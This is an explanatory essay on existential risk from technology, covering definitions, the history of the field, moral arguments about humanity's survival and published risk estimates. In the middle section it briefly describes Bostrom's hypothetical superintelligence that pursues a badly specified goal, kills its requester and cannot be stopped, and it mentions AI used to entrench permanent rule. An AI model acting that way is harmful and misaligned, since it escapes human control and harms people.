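# Long-term thinking and global cooperation as responses to existential risk from technology

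## The risks, the two responses and the evidence about them

Existential risk from technology is the chance that something people have built will end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The worry began with nuclear weapons in 1945, and the main concerns now also include engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). People who take the danger seriously have urged two responses. The first is for people alive today to give real weight to humanity's survival over centuries. The second is for states, and more recently the companies that build the most capable AI systems, to jointly accept limits that none of them would accept alone.

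### What counts as an existential catastrophe

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or an event that permanently destroys most of humanity's prospects. *Existential risk* is the chance of such a catastrophe. A *global catastrophe* is a disaster that causes huge harm worldwide but that humanity could recover from.

Most of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) reserved the term "existential risk" for outcomes that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He excluded a world war with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years because humanity could eventually recover from them, though both would be horrible.

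The journalist Jonathan Schell had drawn much the same line twenty years earlier in *The Fate of the Earth* (Schell, 1982). He imagined a nuclear war that kills most people but leaves a few million alive on a planet they can still inhabit. The species survives and might one day regain its old numbers, so the war is a global catastrophe, by far the worst in history, but not an existential one. If the survivors' descendants never rebuild, and live in small bands for a hundred thousand years without cities, medicine or science, the collapse is existential even though the war killed the same number of people. Humanity is not extinct in this case, but most of what it might have become is lost.

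The word "permanently" makes the definition hard to apply. Ten years after a nuclear war, survivors could not tell whether civilisation would ever recover, so in practice people argue about the odds of recovery. History is mildly reassuring, because medieval society held together after the Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people. But a nuclear war might also damage fields, tools and the climate, which the plague left intact.

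Only *premature* extinction counts as a catastrophe, as the philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, since humanity will die out at some point whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down. The word "prospects" also involves a judgement about what is worth having. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, describe one attempt to resolve these problems. In 2015 Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord proposed to count any event that "causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value", meaning the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. They thought Bostrom's wording handled some cases badly, such as a worldwide tyranny that oppresses people for a time and then falls. The choice of definition matters a good deal for dystopias but hardly at all for extinction.

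### How the three technologies could cause one

The astronomer Carl Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, cited estimates that a nuclear war would immediately kill between several hundred million and 1.1 billion people if the two sides attacked cities. If extinction followed, it would come from the aftermath. In the 1950s scientists mainly feared radioactive dust, but Sagan and his co-authors shifted attention to smoke. Cities set alight by bombs give off black, oily smoke, and firestorms can lift some of the soot into the stratosphere. There it absorbs sunlight, which warms the surrounding air and leaves the ground cold and dark. The heated air also circulates differently and carries fine particles across the equator within weeks, and crops fail far from any target.

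An obvious objection was that hundreds of megatons of atmospheric tests had produced no such cooling. Sagan replied that those explosions came one at a time over many years, above desert, atolls and tundra, where they started no fires. A companion paper, *Long-term biological consequences of nuclear war* (Ehrlich et al., 1983), concluded that human extinction "cannot be excluded". Such caution is warranted, as later modellers disputed how deep and how long the cold would be. The American and Soviet arsenals of 1983, close to 50,000 weapons, were also far larger than today's. Even Schell, who wanted to alarm his readers, conceded that the war may never come, the two sides may not fire everything, the global effects may be moderate, and the living world may withstand them even if they are severe.

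An engineered pathogen copies itself, so whoever releases it needs no arsenal. Natural diseases tend to do limited damage because they kill too quickly to travel far, or spread well but don't kill most of the people they infect. A designer could try to combine high lethality, easy transmission and a long period without symptoms. Beard and Torres cite gene editing as an example of a "dual-use" technology, one that could both treat ageing and help a malicious person make an unnaturally dangerous germ. A pathogen would still be unlikely to reach every island and isolated village easily, so an existential catastrophe may well come through a collapse that the survivors cannot reverse.

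The best-known fear about AI concerns its goals. In a passage that Beard and Torres quote, Bostrom imagined a machine far more intelligent than any human, which its makers ask to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked. It does this because its goal is badly specified and it is too capable for anyone to stop, not out of malice. People could also cause a catastrophe on purpose. A government or company with a decisive lead in AI might make its own rule impossible to overturn, which would be an existential catastrophe without extinction, and others might use AI to design the pathogens just described. The case about AI goals depends much more on argument than the case about nuclear war, for which physicists can at least calculate how soot behaves. People who fully accept the nuclear case can reasonably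 doubt the one about AI goals.

Asteroids and volcanoes could darken the sky in much the same way as burning cities. Research on nuclear winter drew on Luis and Walter Alvarez's 1980 hypothesis that dust from an asteroid impact killed off the dinosaurs. But no one chooses or profits from an eruption. Humans have also lived with natural hazards for some 300,000 years, and we can't use that record to judge the danger from machines and weapons less than a century old.

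Technological dangers depend on human decisions, which is a reason for hope as well as fear, since people can decide differently. The dangers also spread as more people gain access to the technology. Three states had tested nuclear weapons by 1955 and nine have them now, ordinary laboratories have gene-editing methods, and anyone who holds a trained AI system can copy it like any other file. Technological dangers can also grow quickly. *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), signed by Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others, reported that engineers could already build a bomb 2,500 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima ten years before. Schell worried about the speed of nuclear war itself, which would be over before anyone could watch the environmental damage build up and change course.

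### A short history of the two responses

Human extinction is a fairly new idea. Beard and Torres note that naturalists largely denied that any species could die out until Georges Cuvier showed that certain giant bones belonged to extinct mammoths and mastodons. They add that scientists agreed on no mechanism that could kill everyone, other than the universe running down, until the second half of the twentieth century. The atomic bomb changed that, and proposals for joint control came almost at once, beginning with the American Baruch Plan of 1946. Einstein wanted only a supra-national organisation to possess such weapons.

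The manifesto of 1955 contains both responses. Its signatories wrote that if everybody in London, New York and Moscow died, the world might recover in a few centuries, but a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. They asked readers to think of themselves as members of a species, and hoped that all sides "may collectively avert" the peril. They had little faith in arms treaties because they thought any promise not to use hydrogen bombs would lapse once war broke out, since whichever side built them would win. So they called for the abolition of war and welcomed disarmament only as a first step. Two years later Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat started the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both blocs met. The conferences won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

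Philosophers came to the subject more slowly. Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that older ethics had dealt with neighbours and contemporaries, and that technology with effects far into the future created a new duty to act so that genuine human life can continue on Earth. Schell then distinguished the deaths of living people from the extinction of the species, two losses that a nuclear war would cause together. He imagined a substance that sterilised everyone and did no other harm. It would shorten no one's life, but the species would die out. Van Munster and Sylvest, who have reappraised Schell's work, argue that recent writers on planetary politics have neglected how much this nuclear-age thinking shaped their subject.

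Sagan estimated the second loss at some 500 trillion future people, assuming a steady population, lifetimes of about a century and another ten million years of human existence. He concluded that extinction would be a million times worse than a war that kills "only" hundreds of millions. The comparison depends on the assumption that a person who is never born counts as a loss in the way a death does, and most of the moral dispute is about that assumption.

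Beard and Torres date the study of existential risk as a single field to Bostrom's 2002 paper, which treated all the threats together. Research centres followed: the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 (since closed), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012, and the Future of Life Institute in 2014. Much of the money and many of the people came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with given resources. Many of its members hold *longtermism*, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) brought the subject to general readers and gave odds for each threat.

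The field's critics have a point about its origins. Bostrom's early case relied on the hope that humans would one day transcend their biology and on the doctrine that a larger happy population is better. As Beard and Torres observe, most people share neither belief. That limits the audience for the early argument more than it weakens the concern about existential risk, which the signatories of 1955 had reached without those premises. Newcomers from disaster research and earth science have since asked instead what makes societies fragile.

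### Three things people call long-term thinking

Long-term thinking can mean caring about people in the distant future, planning over long horizons, or building institutions that last, and each of these can exist without the others. A philosopher may care a great deal about people living in the year 3000 but have no plan for helping them. The officers who ordered fleets of missile submarines planned decades ahead, for reasons that had little to do with future generations. Lasting institutions can also be harmful, and a tyranny that nobody could ever remove would be an existential catastrophe.

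People often treat evidence of one of these as evidence of another. A survey in which people say they care about future generations does not show that a parliament will fund anything for forty years. A person can also want fewer hydrogen bombs without caring about the distant future. The manifesto said that "mankind" felt vague and abstract to its readers, and reminded them that the danger was to themselves, their children and their grandchildren.

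### Why safety for everyone is hard to pay for

A lower risk of extinction is a *global public good* because it benefits every country, whether or not that country helped reduce the risk. Countries are therefore tempted to *free ride*, which means enjoying the good while leaving others to provide it.

Suppose a safeguard costs 10 billion dollars and is worth 1 billion to each of fifty countries. The total benefit is 50 billion, but a country that paid the full cost alone would lose 9 billion, so none will. If all fifty share the cost, each pays 0.2 billion and comes out 0.8 billion ahead. Even then, any one country can drop out, save its 0.2 billion and still get the full benefit if the others cover the small gap, and each government knows this and knows that the others do too.

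The free-rider problem does not always prevent action, since a large country might value the safeguard at 12 billion by itself and buy it. But the problem is worse for existential risk, for two reasons. Most of the people who would benefit are not yet born, so they cannot contribute or bargain. Reducing the risk also often requires a state to give up an advantage. If it gives up a weapon or slows its AI research, it may fall behind a rival that does not. The free rider in that case adds to the danger as well as failing to contribute.

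### What the evidence can show

Sagan remarked that nobody can test the long-term consequences of nuclear war by experiment, "at least not more than once". An aviation regulator can count crashes, but anyone counting human extinctions will always find zero, so that figure is poor evidence of safety. All the evidence is therefore indirect. Each kind has its own weakness, so a result supported by several kinds deserves more trust than a strong result from one.

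Philosophers can use moral argument to work out what a person who accepts certain premises must also accept, but not whether governments will act on it. Risk calculations make assumptions explicit and show which ones most affect the result, though the inputs are still matters of judgement. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, can identify the incentives under which restraint would hold. But they have to assume the payoffs, and a small change in those can make restraint easy to achieve where it had seemed hopeless.

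Experiments give people a shared threat to deal with and vary one condition at a time, which is the best way to establish cause, but the players risk only a few dollars. Surveys and election results come from far larger groups, and votes have real consequences, though voters have only judged governments on disasters that left survivors.

Historical cases resemble the problem most closely because they involve real states and weapons, but there are few of them, and historians can nearly always find more than one explanation for why a given treaty held. Statistical studies cover more treaties, but most of these deal with less similar matters, such as trade or human rights. The studies are also prone to selection bias. States tend to sign treaties that require what they already meant to do, so signing may have had no effect on their later behaviour. The only evidence about AI itself is the record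 of AI diplomacy and company promises, which covers just a few years, and much of it consists of what governments and firms have said they will do.

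## Moral arguments for protecting humanity's survival

Near the end of *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. He expected most people to choose the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

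Most people are right if only the number of deaths matters. The world had roughly 4.8 billion inhabitants in 1984, so the first step kills about 4.75 billion and the second another 48 million. But Parfit was thinking about what could come afterwards. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If civilisation's whole possible history were a day, everything so far would fit into a fraction of a second. The survivors of the 99% war could still have the rest of that history if they recovered, which Parfit took for granted and Schell did not.

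Parfit thought two very different groups would agree with him about extinction. Classical utilitarians judge outcomes by total happiness, and extinction would remove nearly all the happiness there might ever be. The other group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness and cares about science, the arts and progress towards a just world. They would find extinction terrible because the highest achievements in these areas probably lie ahead. Parfit's favourite example of unfinished work was non-religious ethics, which he said many people had studied systematically only since about 1960. Since this second group's reasons don't rest on total happiness, the argument doesn't need utilitarianism.

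The moral case for protecting humanity's survival needs the idea that something that never comes about can be a serious loss. Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too young. The difference from extinction is that other people will outlive them, and philosophers disagree about why that matters.

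### The size of the future

Bostrom developed the utilitarian answer in a 2003 paper, "Astronomical Waste". Sagan had counted only future people on Earth, and Bostrom added those who might live in space or in computer simulations. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, report his estimate that simulations could support 10³⁸ conscious beings per century in Earth's galactic supercluster, and 10⁵⁸ in all with wider exploration. Faster technological progress would let such lives begin sooner, but a delay would lose only a small part of a future that could last billions of years, while extinction would lose all of it. Bostrom therefore concluded that a utilitarian should care far more about safety than speed.

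He later turned this into a rule of thumb called *maxipok*: when pursuing the impartial good, maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule applies only to doing good for the world at large, so a person who follows it may still have other obligations, such as keeping promises and looking after their children.

William MacAskill's case for longtermism in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) has three premises: future people matter morally as much as people alive today, there could be a great many of them, and people alive today can affect how their lives go. The first premise is hard to deny in small cases. If someone leaves broken glass in a wood and a child steps on it a century later, the delay doesn't make the wound matter less. The second is very likely true if humanity avoids extinction.

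The third claim is harder to accept because most effects of most actions fade or become impossible to trace. MacAskill therefore looks for large, lasting changes that would not have happened anyway. Extinction is the clearest example of a lasting change.

The argument also has a gap when applied to extinction, because its premises support treating future people well but don't establish that it is good for more people to exist. Someone who cares deeply about the child in the wood could still think nothing would be lost if no child were ever born again. A reader can also accept all three premises and think that duties to living people usually come first. The stronger view that the long-term future is *the* first priority usually also relies on the huge number of people who could exist.

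### Arguments that do not add up future lives

Jonas argued for a duty to preserve genuine human life that does not depend on how many lives there will be. He modeled it on a parent's duty to a newborn, whose need obliges whoever can meet it, without any agreement or return. He accepted that people who do not exist have no rights, and thought the duty was owed to the idea of humanity. He concluded that people may gamble with their own lives but not with humanity's existence, however great the possible benefit. For the same reason, he wanted decision makers to give gloomy forecasts more weight than hopeful ones.

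This sets the same limit on what people may do whether the future holds a trillion people or 10⁵⁸. Jonas defended it by arguing that purpose in living nature is good in itself and therefore ought to exist, but many philosophers deny that a fact about nature can create a duty. His ban on gambling is also hard to apply when every option carries some risk. For example, a society that gives up genetic engineering avoids one route to an engineered plague but may lose the vaccine it needs against another plague.

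Samuel Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) starts from the concerns of people alive today. In one of its scenarios, you live a full life, but the Earth is destroyed thirty days after your death. In another, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, everyone has become infertile, so people live out their normal lives but no one is born after them. Scheffler conjectured that many people would lose motivation. A researcher might see little point in working on a cancer treatment that is decades away, and even writing a novel or reforming a school might seem less worthwhile. Most people know that they and everyone they love will die, and still live fairly contentedly. If they would be more upset to learn that no more strangers would be born, their present projects must depend heavily on having successors.

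This is a guess about psychology, and people might adapt better than he expected. It also supports a shorter future than Parfit's. Few people stop working because humanity must end one day, so they seem to need some generations after them, but perhaps not a billion years. Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong the species are of this kind, arising from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He thinks impartial reasons will probably come to favour ending the species, which could leave our descendants with a tragic choice.

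Frick (2017) argues in *On the survival of humanity* that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake. Fanciullo explains the comparison between humanity and natural wonders, great works of art and cultures, which people who value them properly want to preserve. Someone who loves a language wants people to keep speaking it, but need not want as many speakers as possible. Similarly, one can want humanity to last without wanting to maximise the number of happy lives. On this view, Parfit's second step destroys something irreplaceable, regardless of how many people die. It is less clear how much the living should give up to prevent that.

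Others appeal to the past. Sagan, quoted in 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks*, counted the significance of all our ancestors' lives among the losses from extinction. Toby Ord suggests that people can repay earlier generations only by helping later ones, since no one can help the dead. But our ancestors also worked for dynasties and empires that nobody feels bound to continue, and much of the benefit of their work had already been realized by the time they died. This appeal is weak by itself, though it helps explain why humanity might be worth preserving in Frick's sense.

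### What has to continue

These arguments would protect different things. Jonas wanted to preserve human life on Earth. Scheffler's argument requires successors who would recognise our projects and take them up, and Parfit's second group requires a civilisation that does science and pursues justice. A utilitarian could in principle accept any happy beings. *‘Humanity’*, a paper on the meaning of the word, observes that Frick leaves open what the survival of humanity consists in. The paper expresses doubt that many people, when pressed, equate humanity with all living humans, and compares the idea to a corporate body separate from its members.

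Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe separates it from the extinction of *Homo sapiens*. Suppose an advanced AI took control of the world and kept some humans in comfort, but the future had almost no value. The species would survive, yet his definition would count this as an existential catastrophe. If people instead gradually turned themselves into something no longer human, with longer and richer lives, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct, but Bostrom might see no catastrophe. He has even suggested that permanently preventing such a change could be an existential catastrophe.

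His definition also covers a permanent failure to reach technological maturity, roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. Cremer and Kemp object that this puts a fair and sustainable society that lasts a billion years without major technological progress in the same category as extinction by nuclear war. Many people would call such a society a success. Those who would accept any worthy successor to humanity have a different problem, because they need to know that the successor is worthy. If machines replaced humanity and turned out to feel nothing, a utilitarian would have to count the whole future as having no value.

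### Surviving or improving

Under maxipok, anything short of existential catastrophe counts as "OK", so the rule ignores differences between a mediocre future and an excellent one. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that this is a mistake even for strong longtermists. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) make the case more briefly in *Against Maxipok*.

The longer paper splits the benefit of an action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it, with 0 for doing nothing and 1 for taking the action. Then:

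gain = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

The first term is the gain from a better chance of survival, and the second is the gain from a better future. In the paper's example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons create a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but its authoritarian control would become permanent and make the future 5% less valuable. If K₀ is 1, the first term is +0.01 and the second is −0.05. The world government would therefore do more harm than good, but a follower of maxipok would still choose it.

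The result depends on the invented numbers. If the risk were 10%, the expected value would be 0.95 with the same government and 0.90 without it, so the government would be the better choice. The example shows that protecting survival can require too great a sacrifice, but not that it usually does.

Bostrom had a defence, which the paper calls *Dichotomy*. If nearly all possible futures are either close to worthless or close to the best, the second term hardly matters. He said himself that the concept of existential risk is less useful if futures vary continuously. The paper considers three reasons to believe in Dichotomy:

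- Any reasonably good civilisation might drift towards the best one. But an immortal dictator might learn what is right and not care.
- Value might have a ceiling that most surviving societies would nearly reach. A hundred billion happy, free people on an unspoiled Earth already sounds close to ideal. But if goodness has a ceiling and suffering has no floor, even a tiny chance of a hellish future could make survival bad in expectation.
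- The best use of resources might be so much better than the rest that only near-perfect futures count. But different groups may divide the resources between them, and the future would then be as good as the share that went to the best use. 

The paper's case is weakest on persistence, because extinction is permanent and most laws and constitutions do not last even a few centuries. The paper argues that advanced AI, a world government or the division of resources in space could make this century's values and institutions effectively permanent. In that case, delaying those decisions or spreading power more widely could matter as much as preventing extinction, but survival regains much of its priority if later generations can undo those decisions.

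### Whether extinction wrongs anyone

On a *person-affecting* view, one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for someone. People who are never born cannot be worse off, so failing to create them wrongs no one. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes three positions on extinction. On equivalence views, extinction is only as bad as the way it comes about. On further-loss views, the absence of later generations is an additional loss. Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if humanity were gone. For someone with an equivalence view, Parfit's second step is bad only because it adds 48 million deaths, and there might be nothing to regret if everyone freely decided to have no children.

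Parfit's main reply was the *non-identity problem*. A choice between two energy policies changes who meets whom, and so which children are born. After a few centuries, the people alive under one policy would never have existed under the other. If the riskier policy then causes a catastrophe, its victims owe their existence to that policy, so it wasn't worse for any of them as long as their lives were worth living. Yet choosing it still seems wrong. Parfit thought it would be better if officials deciding about nuclear energy didn't hear this argument, because they would make the right decision if they falsely believed the policy was against the victims' interests.

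The reply does not fully cover extinction. In a later paper, Parfit begins with cases in which the same number of people will exist whatever anyone does. He argues that an outcome with better lives can be better even though never existing would not have been worse for the people who live them. Extinction changes the number of people from billions to zero, so a critic can accept everything he says about same-number cases and still deny that the missing lives are a loss.

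The simplest way to count future people is to assume that more happiness is always better. But this leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than billions of people with excellent lives. He rejected this conclusion and tried limiting how much value additional people could add within any one period, but found that this had absurd results too. He admitted that he had not found the theory he needed.

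Many people have the opposite intuition, that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. John Broome objects, in an argument Frick discusses, that this neutrality is "greedy". If adding a person makes two outcomes impossible to rank, they may remain impossible to rank when the addition also slightly hurts someone else. The neutral addition would then cancel a real harm. Extinction changes the population so much that neutrality might cancel even the harm of everyone alive dying. Frick's view offers a way around this problem, because the loss of humanity can be bad even if it is not bad that any particular future person never exists.

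Much of the practical case for reducing existential risk doesn't depend on whether future generations count morally. 80,000 Hours argues that the risks are among the world's most serious problems even if only the present generation counts. The disagreement matters more for measures that help only in the worst case, such as a refuge for a few thousand survivors. A refuge would save few of the people now alive, so it is hard to justify unless the generations that could follow have some value.

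### Neglect of the present and extreme measures

If 10⁵⁸ lives are at stake, almost any harm to living people can look small by comparison. Émile Torres, a former longtermist, has argued that this reasoning could excuse neglect of the poor today, or even atrocities. The worry that it could justify force has some basis in Bostrom's 2002 paper, which recommended being ready to take pre-emptive action as a last resort, even if that infringed another country's sovereignty.

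Cremer and Kemp criticize what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which combines strong longtermism with the two beliefs behind Bostrom's early case, total utilitarianism and transhumanism (the hope of transcending human biology). They argue that a small, well-funded group should not define a danger to everyone according to values that few people share. They also warn of "response risk", the chance that measures against catastrophe do more harm than good.

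Cremer and Kemp's evidence on representativeness is suggestive at best. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% of them men. Neither survey shows what most people think about extinction. Cremer and Kemp also accept that an unpopular view may be true. They argue more convincingly that relying on one contested theory is dangerous when nobody knows which theory is right.

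Longtermists reply that many of the measures they favour, such as preparing for pandemics, also help people alive today, and that their view does not require utilitarianism. Cremer and Kemp answer that other moral theories give reasons to care about extinction but have not yet given good reasons for strong longtermism. That seems fair, and it makes the case for preventing extinction stronger than the case for putting the far future first.

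The objection about extreme measures is harder to answer from within the theory. A longtermist can count lost freedom as a lasting harm, but in the example of the world government, the calculation still favoured that government once the risk was 10%. Rights that no such calculation can override would be a firmer safeguard, as would giving the public a say in which risks to accept, though future generations would still have no vote. Cremer and Kemp favour giving the public a say. They want researchers to state their moral assumptions openly, to study catastrophes separately from the question of what makes extinction bad, and to let a much wider range of people judge the policies.

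## Estimates of the risk and of what reducing it is worth

How much to spend on preventing an existential catastrophe depends on how likely one is and how much the spending would reduce that likelihood. The best-known estimate is from Ord's *The Precipice*, which puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six, with AI at 10%, engineered pandemics at about 3%, and nuclear war and climate change at 0.1% each. Ord put all natural hazards together at one in ten thousand. Most of the remainder was for other technologies and unforeseen dangers.

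These figures are Ord's personal judgements. As Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, he reached the figure for AI by multiplying a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 by a 20% chance that it would then lead to an existential catastrophe. He put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 5%, so his 0.1% estimate of the existential risk from nuclear war implies a roughly 98% chance that humanity would eventually recover from one. The total assumes that people will take serious steps against the dangers. He thought the risk would be about one in three if they did not.

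Ord asked readers not to treat the numbers as objective or precise, and wrote that "their purpose is to show the right order of magnitude" (quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*). In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) judged that the risk from climate change had since fallen and that the risk of nuclear war had risen after Russia invaded Ukraine.

### A tournament and some surveys

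In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were either specialists in particular dangers or "superforecasters", generalists with a good record on questions about the next year or two. For four months they made forecasts, explained them and argued with each other online, and those who persuaded others earned money. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000.

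The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster's figures were 9% and 1%. The table compares the superforecasters' median for each cause with Ord's estimates. The medians for separate causes need not add up to the median total.

| Cause | Ord: existential catastrophe within 100 years | Superforecasters: catastrophe by 2100 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 |
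| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 10% | 2.1% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3% | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 4% | 0.074% |
| All causes | 17% | 9% | 1% |

The specialists' medians for extinction were about 3% from AI and 0.55% from nuclear war. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* finds that Ord's estimate of the total risk is sixteen times the superforecasters'. Ord also counted catastrophes that leave many people alive, such as a permanent tyranny, which explains part of the gap but can't easily explain why he ranks the dangers differently. Superforecasters thought nuclear war about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to wipe out humanity, while Ord thought engineered pandemics about thirty times as dangerous as nuclear war.

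Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of argument neither side had materially changed the other's views.

Newer figures mostly concern AI. In December 2024, AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asked them for the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. It published the results in September 2026. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more.

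A revised version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that the mean estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus in March 2026 was a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. In June 2026, an MIT panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the panel defined a catastrophe as at least a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses. COVID-19 exceeded both thresholds, so the panel's answers are not estimates of existential risk.

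### Why the estimates are weak evidence

Human extinction has never happened, so no one can calculate a rate from past cases. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate". He said in the same interview that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. International Business Times quotes the interview in *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

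Humanity's survival to 2100 would not settle the disagreement either, because the superforecasters gave it a 99% chance and the specialists 94%. Forecasters' records on shorter-term questions might help, and 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. But over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between accuracy and views on long-term risk. The AI results are a reason to expect powerful systems sooner than the superforecasters did, but they provide little evidence about whether such systems would kill people.

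The wording of a question can affect estimates more than what the respondent knows. Members of the public gave a median estimate for extinction of 5% when researchers asked for a percentage, but one in 15 million when researchers asked for odds and gave examples of rare events. Specialists are probably more consistent, but AI researchers surveyed in 2024 estimated that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, yet could not take over every occupation until 2098.

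The estimates also depend on who responds. About 42% of the tournament's specialists had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and half the specialists dropped out. Only about one in ten of the AI researchers invited to the survey replied. Participants who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for pathogens and nuclear weapons, which suggests that a general disposition to worry affects all three estimates.

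Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such percentages sound scientific and give authority to claims with no data behind them. She is right that the figures are more precise than the evidence allows. But a government that spends nothing on a danger is also acting on an estimate, that the risk is close to zero, and it has no better evidence for it. It seems reasonable to treat any risk from about 1% to 20% for the century as a serious possibility, and to ask which decisions depend on where in that range the risk falls.

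### What a lower risk is worth

A higher risk would seem to make reducing it more valuable. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that this is often false. His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, gives every century that humanity survives the same value v and assumes the same risk of extinction r in each. The expected value of the future is then

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

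If Ord's estimate of a one in six risk is right, the future is worth only as much as five centuries like this one, because humanity will probably not last much longer than that.

Now suppose a programme cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r, and surviving it is worth v/r (this century plus everything expected afterwards). The gain is

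f × r × v/r = f × v

The r cancels because a higher risk means that the programme prevents more catastrophes, but that the future after each one prevented is expected to be shorter. If the risk r is 1/6 and the programme cuts it by a fraction f of 0.1, the risk falls from 16.7% to 15% and the gain is 0.1v, a tenth of the value of one century. That is a great deal by ordinary standards, but far less than the astronomical values in Bostrom's argument.

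Thorstad tries several changes that might restore the larger figure. If value grows linearly, so that the tenth century is worth ten times the first, cutting this century's risk by 10% gains 0.5v when the risk is 20% per century. If value grows with the square of time, the gain is 4.5v. Cutting the risk by 10% in this and every future century gains about 0.56v. None of these changes makes the gain enormous while the risk stays that high.

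The exception is the *time of perils*, the hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the next few centuries. Suppose the risk is one in six this century and one in 10,000 in every later one. Surviving this century is then worth 10,000v, and the same 10% cut gains about 167v. The result depends heavily on how long the danger lasts and how low the risk then falls. Thorstad's formula gives these gains for a 10% cut in this century's risk, with the risk at one in six until the danger passes:

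| Length of the perilous period | Later risk of 1 in 10,000 per century | Later risk of 1 in 100 per century |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 century | 167v | 1.7v |
| 2 centuries | 139v | 1.4v |
| 10 centuries | 32v | 0.4v |
| 20 centuries | 5.3v | 0.15v |
| 50 centuries | 0.12v | 0.1v |

Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend with someone who faces the same daily chance for a year. The first should do almost anything to survive the weekend. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

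### Whether the danger will pass

Anyone who expects humanity to last for millions of years already believes that the risk will fall. If it stayed at one in six per century, the chance of surviving another 10,000 years would be about one in 80 million. Supporting the hypothesis requires a reason to think that the risk will fall soon and far enough.

Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would grow wiser. Ord compares it to an adolescent who may yet acquire patience, prudence and unity. Thorstad replies that neither explains why this should happen quickly or how it would reduce the risk more than a thousandfold. Uniting the world, for example, would multiply the number of people a government cares for by only twenty if its country already holds 5% of the world's people. This reply is incomplete, since a united world might also remove the cause of some dangers altogether, including war between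 states. But Thorstad is right that hope for a wiser species is a weak argument by itself.

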